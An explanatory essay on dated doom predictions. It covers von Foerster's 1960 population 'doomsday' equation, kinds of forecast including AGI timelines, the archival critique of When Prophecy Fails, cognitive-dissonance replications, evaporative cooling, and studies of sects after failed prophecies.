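# Dated predictions of climate and AI catastrophe, and what happened when the dates passed

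## What is a dated doom prediction, and when has one failed?

A dated doom prediction is a claim that a catastrophe will happen by a stated year or within a stated number of years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gathered about 280 of these predictions from two public lists. The earliest dates from the Jewish revolt against Rome in 66–70 CE, and in most of them God is the destroyer. After 1945, when humans had nuclear weapons that might destroy the world, forecasters began to predict catastrophes caused by people and their machines.

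Two groups of modern forecasters take their dates from science and engineering. One group writes about climate change and about the oil and other resources that industrial society runs on. It includes the American ecologist Guy McPherson, who predicted human extinction within years. The other group writes about artificial intelligence and usually predicts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence will arrive. AGI is an AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. AI forecasters disagree about whether such a machine would be a catastrophe, so predicting a date for AGI does not by itself amount to predicting doom.

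### Event, date, probability, condition

A dated doom prediction has four parts: the event, the date, the probability the forecaster gives the event, and the condition under which the prediction holds. Forecasters often leave out one or two of these, and readers then supply whatever they like. A 1960 paper whose date passed on 13 November 2026 is a good example.

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and looked for a curve to fit them.

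The simplest model of a population is exponential growth. If $N$ is the number of people and $a$ is births minus deaths per person per year, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN.$$

With $a$ constant, the population doubles at fixed intervals and stays finite at every date. Biologists usually go on to assume that $a$ falls as $N$ rises, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might keep its members alive better than a small one. They therefore let $a$ rise with $N$, almost in proportion, which makes total growth roughly proportional to $N^2$. The solution, with constants fitted to the data, is

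$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average, which is quite good for two thousand years of guesswork about population.

The bottom of the fraction is roughly the number of years left until late 2026. As that number shrinks to zero, the fraction grows without limit. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and about 27 billion for 2020. With one year left it gives 179 billion, and with one month left about 2 trillion. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) shows this more simply by plotting $1/N$ instead of the population $N$. In this model $1/N$ falls by the same amount every year, so it follows a straight line that must reach zero. At that point $N$ is infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity.

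Under the formula, the population's doubling time is always about half the time remaining before the predicted date. The paper's printed factor of 0.445 does not follow from its own equation. Demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby, according to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The formula would have required doubling times that short from the spring of 2025.

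The world had roughly 3 billion people in 1960 and now has around 8.3 billion, a United Nations figure cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The growth rate instead peaked in the 1960s, around the time the paper came out, and the birth rate has since fallen by about half. According to the United Nations' *World Population Day* page, two-thirds of people now live where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the level that keeps a population steady.

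Writers disagree about when world population departed from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the first divergence within a few years of the forecast's publication, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern gives a date around 1993. Yakovenko, who refitted the curve with newer data, finds that the data depart from it only after 2000. The dates probably differ partly because the writers look at different measures, since growth can slow for years before total population falls visibly below the curve. Two years after the original paper, the public health expert Harold Dorn remarked that its forecast would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable.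 If MacEachern is right, the curve held for some thirty years, much longer than Dorn predicted.

The predicted event was that population would "approach infinity", which is physically impossible, so a reader has to translate it into something observable, such as a population many times larger than today's. The date was partly a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, a window from May 2021 to May 2032, and von Foerster picked a Friday the thirteenth near the middle. It was also his birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. The paper gave no probability. The 5.5-year margin assumes the curve is right and measures only how tightly the data fix the date.

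Directly under its title, the paper stated that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Two weeks later, the Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) left out that condition. The omission changes the verdict, because growth did not continue as before and the conditional prediction was therefore never tested. The paper had also described a way to prevent doomsday, a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Birth rates did halve, but Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility he says von Foerster did not allow for.

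The condition does not protect every claim from failure, however. Von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would very probably keep pace with population for at least three more generations. Taken as a population forecast, the formula failed well before November 2026, because it gave 27 billion people for 2020, when fewer than 8 billion were alive.

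### Four kinds of forecast

A flat forecast names an event and a date without a condition or probability, such as "civilisation will collapse by 2030." It fails when the date passes without the event, which researchers on prophecy call disconfirmation. The only remaining dispute is whether the event happened. People could hardly disagree about extinction, but a forecaster who predicted "collapse" without specifying what would count can go on finding signs of it indefinitely.

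A conditional deadline is a claim that people must act by a certain date to avoid harm that may come much later. Suppose a scientist warns that emissions must halve by 2030 or an ice sheet will be lost over the following centuries. If 2030 passes without catastrophe, the warning hasn't failed, because the scientist never predicted one for that year. The warning would fail if the world missed the deadline and the ice sheet survived anyway, or if later action turned out to be enough. If the world acts in time, nobody can test the warning directly. This makes conditional deadlines hard to refute and easy to misreport as unconditional forecasts.

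A scenario is a story about how events might go, with dates to make it concrete. "AI 2027", published in 2025, is an example. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so one wrong detail refutes very little. Readers can still check the dated steps as they come due, and they can hold the writer to any probability they gave for the main event.

A probability distribution spreads 100% over all the possible years. AI forecasters call theirs a timeline. Here is an invented one for the arrival of AGI, as someone might have drawn it up at the start of 2026:

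| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | – |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the first year by which the cumulative probability of AGI passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail, since AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but cannot arrive before the forecast begins.

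This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, and a journalist may well print that as a prediction, but the forecaster also gives a 77% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If it does, the forecast has not failed, though the forecaster should shift some probability to later years. Reaching the end of 2040 without AGI would count more against the forecast, but the forecaster gave even that a 20% chance. A distribution fails outright only if it gave no chance to what happened. Otherwise it is only more or less accurate, and the fairest test uses many forecasts together. For example, about four in five of the events that someone gives an 80% chance should occur.

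Some warnings have a probability but no date. Shendruk observes that the most prominent warnings today are often of this type, including "p(doom)", the chance that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. The passage of time alone can never disconfirm such a probability.

### What forecasters do when the date passes

A forecaster can respond in several ways when a predicted date has passed or is about to. To tell these responses apart, readers need documents, above all the original wording of the prediction.

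| Response | What the forecaster does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Openly admits that the prediction was wrong | A dated statement in which the forecaster names the prediction and calls it wrong |
| Revision | Openly changes the date, probability or method, and gives reasons | The old and new figures, with the reason for the change |
| Redating | Moves the date and keeps the prediction and its argument | Two texts with the same argument and different dates |
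| Reinterpretation | Claims that the prediction came true in another sense, or meant something else | A later explanation to compare with the original wording |
| Quiet abandonment | Stops repeating the prediction without saying that it failed | Later work on the same subject from which the prediction has vanished |

The United Nations has publicly revised its population forecast. In 2024 John Wilmoth, the head of its Population Division, said the chance that world population will peak this century was about 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. The Los Angeles Times (2024) version of the story attributed the change to lower fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China.

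The doomsday equation is harder to classify. Von Foerster died in 2002, so nobody can know what he would have said in November 2026. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found that he defended the article against critics, never revealed whether he meant it as a warning or a satire, and never wrote about human demography again. That resembles quiet abandonment, but the evidence is thin because he left the subject altogether, decades before his date.

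Other people have kept using the equation. *Hominid evolution* (2010) retains it but prefers a later singularity, because that matches the distant past better. Because it gives a reason for the new date, this redating is almost a revision. Yakovenko's refit is a full revision. He moves the singularity to 2030 and replaces infinity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in that year. The United Nations count is already slightly above his maximum, although he fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run a little lower. He also suggests that the "doomsday" predicted in 1960 now seems to be arriving, in the form of falling births. This is reinterpretation, since a shrinking population is close to the reverse of the original prediction.

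Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues instead that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster never believed doomsday would come in 2026. The original text gives this claim a good deal of support, though its timing, a week before the predicted date, invites suspicion. Von Foerster and his co-authors ran their curve backwards to find a hypothetical first human, "Adam", and cheerfully reported that he had lived 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

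## Did the best-known study of failed prophecy describe what really happened?

The idea that believers cling harder to a prediction after it fails owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small flying-saucer group near Chicago whose leader had predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954. The psychologists reported that when no flood came, the members believed more firmly than before and began trying to win converts. Scholars of psychology, religion and early Christianity repeated the story for decades. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' own notes and concluded that its central claims were false.

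### The flood that was due on 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin was a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, who believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she met Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former Christian missionaries. They became her most important followers. Her messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and promised that flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Laughead announced this to editors and publishers in late summer. The psychologists read about it in a Chicago newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

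The followers who gathered at Martin's house on 20 December had learned a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed the metal from their clothes. Martin sent them hurrying outside more than once to meet a saucer. Early the next morning, when no saucer had come, she wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. This "Christmas message" reinterpreted the prediction by adding a condition that nobody had mentioned before the date passed.

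Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves. They announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope for a late pickup, but again none came. Martin soon fled Chicago because she feared the authorities would put her in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children. The psychologists blamed these troubles for the end of the movement and wrote that Martin and the Laugheads had kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken and lasting."

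### Why failure should have led to recruiting

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. Festinger's theory is that people try to reduce it by changing one of the things in conflict. Laughead, for example, had lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings. He couldn't undo that or make the flood arrive. He could either give up the prophecy and accept that he had lost his job for nothing, or keep believing it and find some reason why the flood hadn't come. Such a reason is unconvincing on its own, so the psychologists expected believers to seek converts, since a belief feels more likely to be true when more people share it.

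They did not expect this of every disappointed believer. They set five conditions:

1. The person believes deeply, and the belief affects how they act.
2. They have done something for it that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believer recognises this.
5. The believer has the support of other believers.

People find it hard to give up a belief they hold deeply and have made sacrifices for, but a plain refutation also makes it hard to keep believing. The psychologists expected someone who faced the failed prophecy alone to give up the belief, and believers who faced it together to keep it and start recruiting.

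They also applied this theory to the Millerites, American Christians who had expected Christ to return in 1844, and hinted that it might explain the missionary zeal of the first Christians after the crucifixion. Recruiting by Martin's followers after 21 December would support the theory only if they had recruited less eagerly before that date.

### Recruiting before the date

Kelly worked from 1950s magazines and from Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, where a box of notes, telephone logs and transcripts had recently become available to researchers. Kelly found a publicity campaign that ran for most of 1954. Festinger and his colleagues had described only a brief spurt in August and September, followed by secrecy. In April Martin was already writing down instructions from her aliens to look for followers, and in May a message told her to "spread the news." That month Laughead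 wrote about the messages in a magazine called *Roundhouse*. In September *Roundhouse* printed his August announcement, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings, although the psychologists had stated that apparently none of the fifty or so recipients had published it. Martin also took her message to local high-school students, and complained that the police were following her because of it.

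Some of Kelly's most vivid evidence is weaker than it looks, because it dates from after the saucers had first failed to arrive. On 18 December Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day the researchers recorded that Martin was passing callers on to "lieutenants". A defender of the book could count this as recruiting after a disappointment. The evidence from April to early December predates that disappointment, and it is enough to show that the group was looking for converts all along.

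Two visits that Kelly compares show how much Festinger and his colleagues' interpretation depended on the date. Early in December a man called at Martin's house to sell cemetery plots. She told him that this was the least of her worries and invited him in, and she and another follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. Festinger and his colleagues placed this visit in the period of minimal recruiting. On 18 December a US Air Force sergeant came, and Martin lectured him for more than an hour and a half. They cited his visit as a good illustration of the energy the group now put into recruiting. The sergeant's lecture was somewhat longer, but he had telephoned for an appointment, while the salesman had come on other business.

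The members' change in attitude to the press is the best evidence left for the book's version, but Kelly has a more mundane explanation. Before the 21st, they were busy preparing to leave the planet, and the newspapers were making fun of them. When they didn't leave, they wanted to tell their side of the story.

### "Brother Henry"

Riecken's own part in the events undermines the study even more. In November Martin introduced him to the others as "Brother Henry", a title she had given nobody else, and asked whether he had a message for them. He later told a member that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods. In early December he wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message at all.

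On the night of 20–21 December, after the saucers had failed to appear, Martin produced a first message to explain what had happened. Riecken mocked it, pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and left the house. Laughead followed him. While Martin wept indoors and warned of black horses that breathed germs into people, Riecken confessed to weak faith and asked Laughead to help him. Laughead replied with a long speech, saying he had given up nearly everything, had cut every tie and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took the speech as confirmation of Festinger's theory. He went back inside and declared that all his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened "fantastically" and started writing. The result was the Christmas message.

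Kelly holds that Riecken drove all of this. That goes slightly too far, because Martin had begun explaining the failure away before Riecken stepped in. But the group revered Riecken, and he rejected her first explanation and then announced that he was satisfied. Nobody can now tell whether she would have managed a second attempt if he had not done this, or whether anyone would have stayed to hear it. One of the five conditions was the support of other believers, and the researchers were supplying a good deal of it. They and their paid observers made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

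The observers interfered in other ways. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a shining man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams also faked messages from space for another member. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laughead children, whose aunt feared their parents were neglecting them, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop. A university official then had the psychologist drop the case.

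### What became of the group and its belief

On Christmas Day a newly arrived observer, Marsh Ray, found the members leaderless, waiting for a sign and not recruiting anyone. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prediction or the Christmas message.

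Kelly calls this recantation, but the word is too strong for most of it. In 1955, neither Martin nor Laughead admitted that the prediction had been wrong. They reinterpreted it, claiming that it had meant something else. Martin's later silence was abandonment. Her statement in Arizona comes closest to a retraction, because it rules out dated predictions in general. Kelly found no formal recantation by either of the Laugheads, and he accepts that members kept believing for some days after the 21st. But a few days of belief followed by decades of silence is far from a "lasting" faith, and it does not support a theory of how religions survive for centuries.

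Kelly also accuses the researchers of deliberate misrepresentation. Their notes support him on the recruiting and on Riecken's role, because the researchers recorded in 1954 what they left out of their 1956 book. The notes are weaker evidence that the researchers knew belief had collapsed. Kelly's main evidence for that collapse comes from magazines and from Martin's later life, and some of it dates from after the book appeared.

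Festinger weakened his case by later describing the group as more committed than his original study had. In the 1956 book, he and his colleagues counted 33 people at the group's meetings in Michigan. Only eight were heavily committed, and eighteen could hardly be called members. They also described several people who drifted away before the final deadline. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote of a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages.

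### What the defenders say

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He wanted more on how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly's paper contains an answer. Festinger and his colleagues never thought the Millerites should have given up Christianity in 1844, only their belief in the date. By the same standard, continuing to believe in aliens doesn't count as a survival of Martin's prophecy. Kelly is right about what the book set out to test, but Gulyas's criticism has merit because Martin and the Laugheads dropped the date and kept the worldview that had produced it, which a record of failed dates alone would miss.

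Psychologists have mostly defended the theory rather than the case. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones (2026) replied to a *New Yorker* article that had questioned whether cognitive dissonance exists. They point out that Festinger and his colleagues set precise conditions and never predicted that belief would always grow stronger or stay that way forever. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't support the book's claim that the faith lasted in this case.

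The Harmon-Joneses also cite a 1975 controlled experiment in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true believed more strongly in his divinity after reading it. This is much closer to a failed prophecy than most laboratory work on dissonance, although the participants had not quit jobs or waited for a predicted date.

### Dissonance in the laboratory

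Psychologists have tested the theory in thousands of experiments, so it doesn't depend on what happened in Martin's group. In one standard method, called "induced compliance", the experimenter gets people to argue for something they oppose and then measures whether their opinion has changed. According to the usual version of the theory, opinions should change most among people who felt free to refuse. Those who were only following instructions have an excuse for what they wrote, so they have less dissonance to reduce.

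Many of the classic experiments were very small. One from 1983 had ten students in each of three groups and found a very large effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues redesigned that experiment and ran it in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis after exclusions, including students who had guessed the experiment's purpose.

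In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form saying so. The experimenter simply told a second group to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Most had already rated it at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's rating had changed.

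| Average rating | Argued for the unpopular policy, free to refuse | Argued for it, told to begin | Wrote on other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the first survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

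The reminder made students feel much freer, as intended, but it made no difference to their opinions. Arguing for the policy raised support by about half a point more than writing about something else did. That difference is 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 2.40 for the main effect in the 1983 experiment.

The small effect of writing could come from dissonance or from self-persuasion. Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency and did not depend on free choice, and the students who argued against their own view did feel more conflicted. But students who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for a fee rise may also persuade themselves. Among those who argued for the policy and were free to refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted supported it least afterwards. This fits poorly with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort, though Vaidis and colleagues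 caution that they didn't design the study to test this.

The Harmon-Joneses object that students in the "told to begin" group still felt moderately free, so they too had dissonance to reduce. Two other research teams re-analysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because students who were already less opposed to the fee rise may also have felt freer. The Harmon-Joneses also question the choice to replicate the 1983 paper, since only one of its two experiments had shown the effect. That complaint is reasonable, but it also suggests that the classic finding was weakly supported from the start. The replication team answered its critics in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), and the dispute continues.

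Even a perfect replication would not have settled the question about prophecy, because a student who spends a few minutes arguing for higher fees has very little in common with a doctor who has lost his job over a predicted flood.

### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, also drew on *When Prophecy Fails* in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), an essay now on LessWrong, a website where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He accepted that groups often become more fanatical after a prophecy fails, but doubted that dissonance was the whole explanation.

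Yudkowsky's alternative comes from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls even if none of them slows down. In a group of believers, the doubters are like the fast atoms. Suppose ten members rate their conviction out of ten, and three say 4, three say 6 and four say 9, for an average of 6.6. If the prophecy fails and the three who said 4 leave, the average rises to 7.7, although nobody has become more convinced. Yudkowsky adds that the remaining members may then really become more extreme, because the moderates who restrained them have gone and they hear mostly from one another.

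He took one detail from the 1956 book, that a member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. His other examples were a split among the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand and an online mailing list whose libertarian members left after a stream of insults. He concluded from these examples that a group should be slow to eject its dissenters.

Kelly's findings damage the essay's starting example more than its mechanism. Martin's group did lose its less committed members first. One new follower went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. But the people who stayed did not form a hardened core that carried on, and within weeks hardly any group was left, so the case is not an example of a cult that came back stronger. A group's average commitment still rises when doubters leave first and enough believers remain. The idea doesn't depend on Festinger either, since a commenter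 on a later LessWrong post, *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, said Russell Hardin had proposed the same mechanism before Yudkowsky did.

Readers of the essay had some warning about its main source, because a commenter, Paul Crowley, quoted a 2011 *Slate* article reporting that no follow-up study of other groups had found the predicted surge in recruiting. The metaphor still spread, and people applied it to their own circles. In December 2022 someone posted *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that overlaps heavily with the AI-risk community. Two days after Kelly's paper came out in November 2025, a LessWrong commenter cited *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* in a discussion of the paper.

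Such claims are hard to check from outside, because a group that has lost its doubters looks much like one whose members have all grown more certain. To tell them apart, someone would have to record how strongly each member believed before and after the date, and keep track of who left.

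## What do groups and experts usually do after a missed date?

Researchers who looked in other groups for the surge of recruiting described in *When Prophecy Fails* rarely found it. Many still accepted the book's claim that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Scholars now dispute that claim too, partly because they disagree about what counts as surviving.

### Why scholars thought most groups survive

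J. Gordon Melton, an American scholar of new religions, rejected the recruiting theory in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), forty years before Kelly's archival work on the Martin group. He pointed out that the group had sought press coverage before the date of its predicted flood, and recommended discarding the theory until someone observed the same pattern in another group. But he agreed that groups survive failed predictions. He argued that members share a wider doctrine, rituals and friendships, while outsiders notice only the prediction. People on the edge of the group may leave when the date passes, but committed members have good reason to stay and look for an explanation together.

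Groups usually settle on an explanation he called spiritualization, which holds that the event did happen, but invisibly. One of his examples is the Universal Link, a network that formed around an Englishman named Richard Grave. In 1961 Grave reported visits from a Christlike figure, who promised to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Members in Europe and America expected something spectacular, but nothing visible happened. Nellie Cain, who belonged to a group in Michigan, wrote that the disappointed had taken the words too literally. A year later she reported ample evidence of a great outpouring of spiritual energy, a claim that, unlike the original promise, no observation could refute.

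Melton's other process, reaffirmation, is social. Believers gather, pray and encourage one another until the group feels whole again. On 22 October 1844, the last date on which the Millerites expected Christ to return, the members at Port Gibson, New York, waited in Hiram Edson's barn until midnight. Some went home at dawn. Edson led the others in prayer, and they set out to comfort fellow believers in the area. On the way he concluded that the date was right, but that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly temple that day and had work to do there before coming to earth. The people who accepted his reading became the Seventh-day Adventists. William Miller, who had made the original calculation, confessed his error, which Melton calls an extreme minority position.

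Melton built on the work of the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, who had listed three ways groups adapt. They can admit that the date was wrong and set another, blame someone for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton thought the first was usually temporary. Some Millerites did set new dates, including one in 1854, but fewer people accepted each successive date. A claim that the prophecy was fulfilled invisibly doesn't lose support in this way.

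Lorne Dawson, a Canadian sociologist, reviewed the field again in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists* (1999). He sorted the ways groups cope into recruiting, rationalising and reaffirming. Groups rationalised by saying that the prophecy had come true spiritually, that God was testing them, that someone had made a human error, or that others were to blame. Dawson thought a group was more likely to survive if its members supported one another, its leader explained the failure quickly and firmly, and its doctrine covered much more than the prediction. He thought a vague prophecy and ritual around the date also helped. He warned against relying on the Martin group because so many of its members were researchers. But Kelly quotes him as concluding that Festinger and his colleagues were right to expect many groups to survive.

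### Kelly's recount

Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argued that, contrary to Melton and Dawson, the most common outcome is the end of the group. His first objection is survivorship bias. A group that breaks up within weeks leaves few records and nobody to interview, while a group that lasts may publish its own history and welcome visiting sociologists. This bias can easily reverse a result. Suppose that 100 groups set a date and 80 of them collapse when it passes. If scholars hear about all 20 survivors but only 8 of the groups that collapsed, they will report that 71% of groups survive, when the true figure is 20%.

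Nobody knows how large the bias is, because nobody has a list of all the groups that set a date. Kelly's second objection is easier to check. He went back to the case studies cited as examples of survival and found that several of the groups had died, including the Martin group, which Melton and Dawson had both counted as a survivor. Of the five groups that Kelly says Melton counted as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost a large part of its membership, and nobody can verify what became of another, which leaves at most one clear survivor. Dawson's list included a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, that no longer existed according to his own source.

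This seriously damages the earlier reviews. It is weaker support for Kelly's own claim that demise is the usual outcome, because his count uses the same small and haphazard collection of cases. That claim also depends on how "demise" is defined. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the Millerite movement, which Melton puts at about 50,000 people, had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that several million present-day Millerites "were not informed of this fact." Both descriptions are defensible, because the organisation that had expected Christ in 1844 broke up, but some of its members founded churches that grew enormous.

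Kelly also claims that a prophecy based on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, does less harm when it fails than one based on a personal revelation or on a leader's claim to divinity or psychic powers. This may be because a Millerite could blame Miller's arithmetic and go on trusting the Bible, as millions of other Christians did. Martin's followers had no comparable authority left to trust, since the flood prediction and most of her other teachings came from the same messages.

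The cases fit this only roughly. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a divine child called Shiloh. No child appeared, and she died soon afterwards. According to Melton, most of her followers stayed. One of them, George Turner, explained that God had taken Shiloh straight from the womb to heaven, but he later discredited himself by predicting that the child would return in 1820. John Wroe, who set no date, became the next leader, and his followers carried on. However, Southcott had identified herself with a woman in the Book of Revelation, so her followers could draw on both kinds of authority. Many other prophets have also mixed the two.

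### Groups that researchers watched

Survivorship bias matters less when researchers find a group before its date, or soon afterwards, and follow it whatever happens. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published such a study in 1962, about a Pentecostal church whose leader, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to have prophesied an imminent nuclear attack. On 4 July, 135 members went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. When they came out, Mrs. Shepard asked whether they had "had victory", and they answered together that they had. They reread her recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. They kept their belief but made no effort to recruit, although reporters were following the story.

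Hardyck and Braden suggested that these believers had enough support from one another not to need converts for reassurance. The believers had also faced less ridicule than Martin's followers, so they had less need to justify themselves to outsiders.

The sociologist Robert Balch tested the theory on a sect in Missoula, Montana, that had split from the Baha'i faith. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had gone to prison in 1969 for sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient and decided there that he was a figure from biblical prophecy. Jensen predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters, and some had run up large debts to build them.

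The researchers waited underground with the believers. In one shelter, the predicted time passed almost without comment. At about half past eight, a large group, including Balch, went out to a restaurant, and nobody mentioned the bombs. By midnight about two-thirds of the people there had left. Jensen moved the war to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May. He later admitted that by then he was "grasping at straws." He also said that calls from reporters as far away as Australia had fulfilled a verse in Revelation about an angel pouring a bowl into the air. His followers preferred his comparison with Noah, who in Baha'i teaching predicted the flood several times before it came.

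About 80 people had attended the sect's feast on the eve of the predicted war. On 16 May, 36 came, and Jensen urged them to teach the faith as never before. He had brought a box of his books for them to give away, but nobody took any. By 27 September, attendance had fallen to 11. Some of the original 80 were friends and relatives who had never really believed, so the drop exaggerates the loss of faith. Even so, the group had recruited energetically before the date and almost stopped afterward.

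Six months later, Balch and colleagues could find only four defectors from the sect in Missoula, but everyone in the Arkansas branch had left, and only about five believers remained in Colorado and Wyoming combined. The researchers blamed the general demoralisation on poor organisation. Jensen had made no plan for reaching his scattered followers, and those in Missoula did not meet for more than two weeks. Mrs. Shepard's shelters, by contrast, had an intercom, so her leaders could answer doubts at once. This difference supports Dawson's point about quick, firm leadership, though the comparison covers only two groups.

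Balch kept returning to the sect, and in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty predicted dates by 1995, eighteen of them set by Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase. They also wrote that nobody defected for six months after the first failure, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account. Much as Festinger would have predicted, the leaders issued a press release after every failure and urged members to recruit. In November 1993, after two failed attempts to predict the nuclear destruction of New York, Chase denied having made any mistake. Almost a year later, after five more failed prophecies, he announced "a 100 percent track record".

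Ordinary members reacted differently. In 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to bombard the earth, they talked about it eagerly but made hardly any preparations. Some suggested in advance that God might be testing them again, or that Jensen was only human. Members had made the same excuses in 1980, after the date passed. By the 1990s most of them paid little attention to the dates. A senior member said they had become "immune", and that most would be shocked if a prediction came true. Those who left in those years did so mainly over doctrine and over a new governing council that interfered in their private lives. In 1994 the sect had 66 members in Montana and fewer than twenty elsewhere.

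Jehovah's Witnesses have had the same experience on a far larger scale. The leaders who went on to found the movement adopted the dates 1874, 1878 and 1881, and later dates followed. Zygmunt studied this history in 1970, and Richard Singelenberg studied Dutch Witnesses after a date in 1975. According to Kelly, both found that recruiting suffered when a prophecy failed. Yet the Witnesses now have millions of members, so such a slump need not be permanent. *Prophecy and Dissonance*, a 2009 reassessment, criticises scholars for reducing the test of Festinger's theory to whether believers proselytise. The criticism is fair, because the theory also concerned conviction, and Mrs. Shepard's church kept its conviction without seeking converts.

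### Family Radio and 21 May 2011

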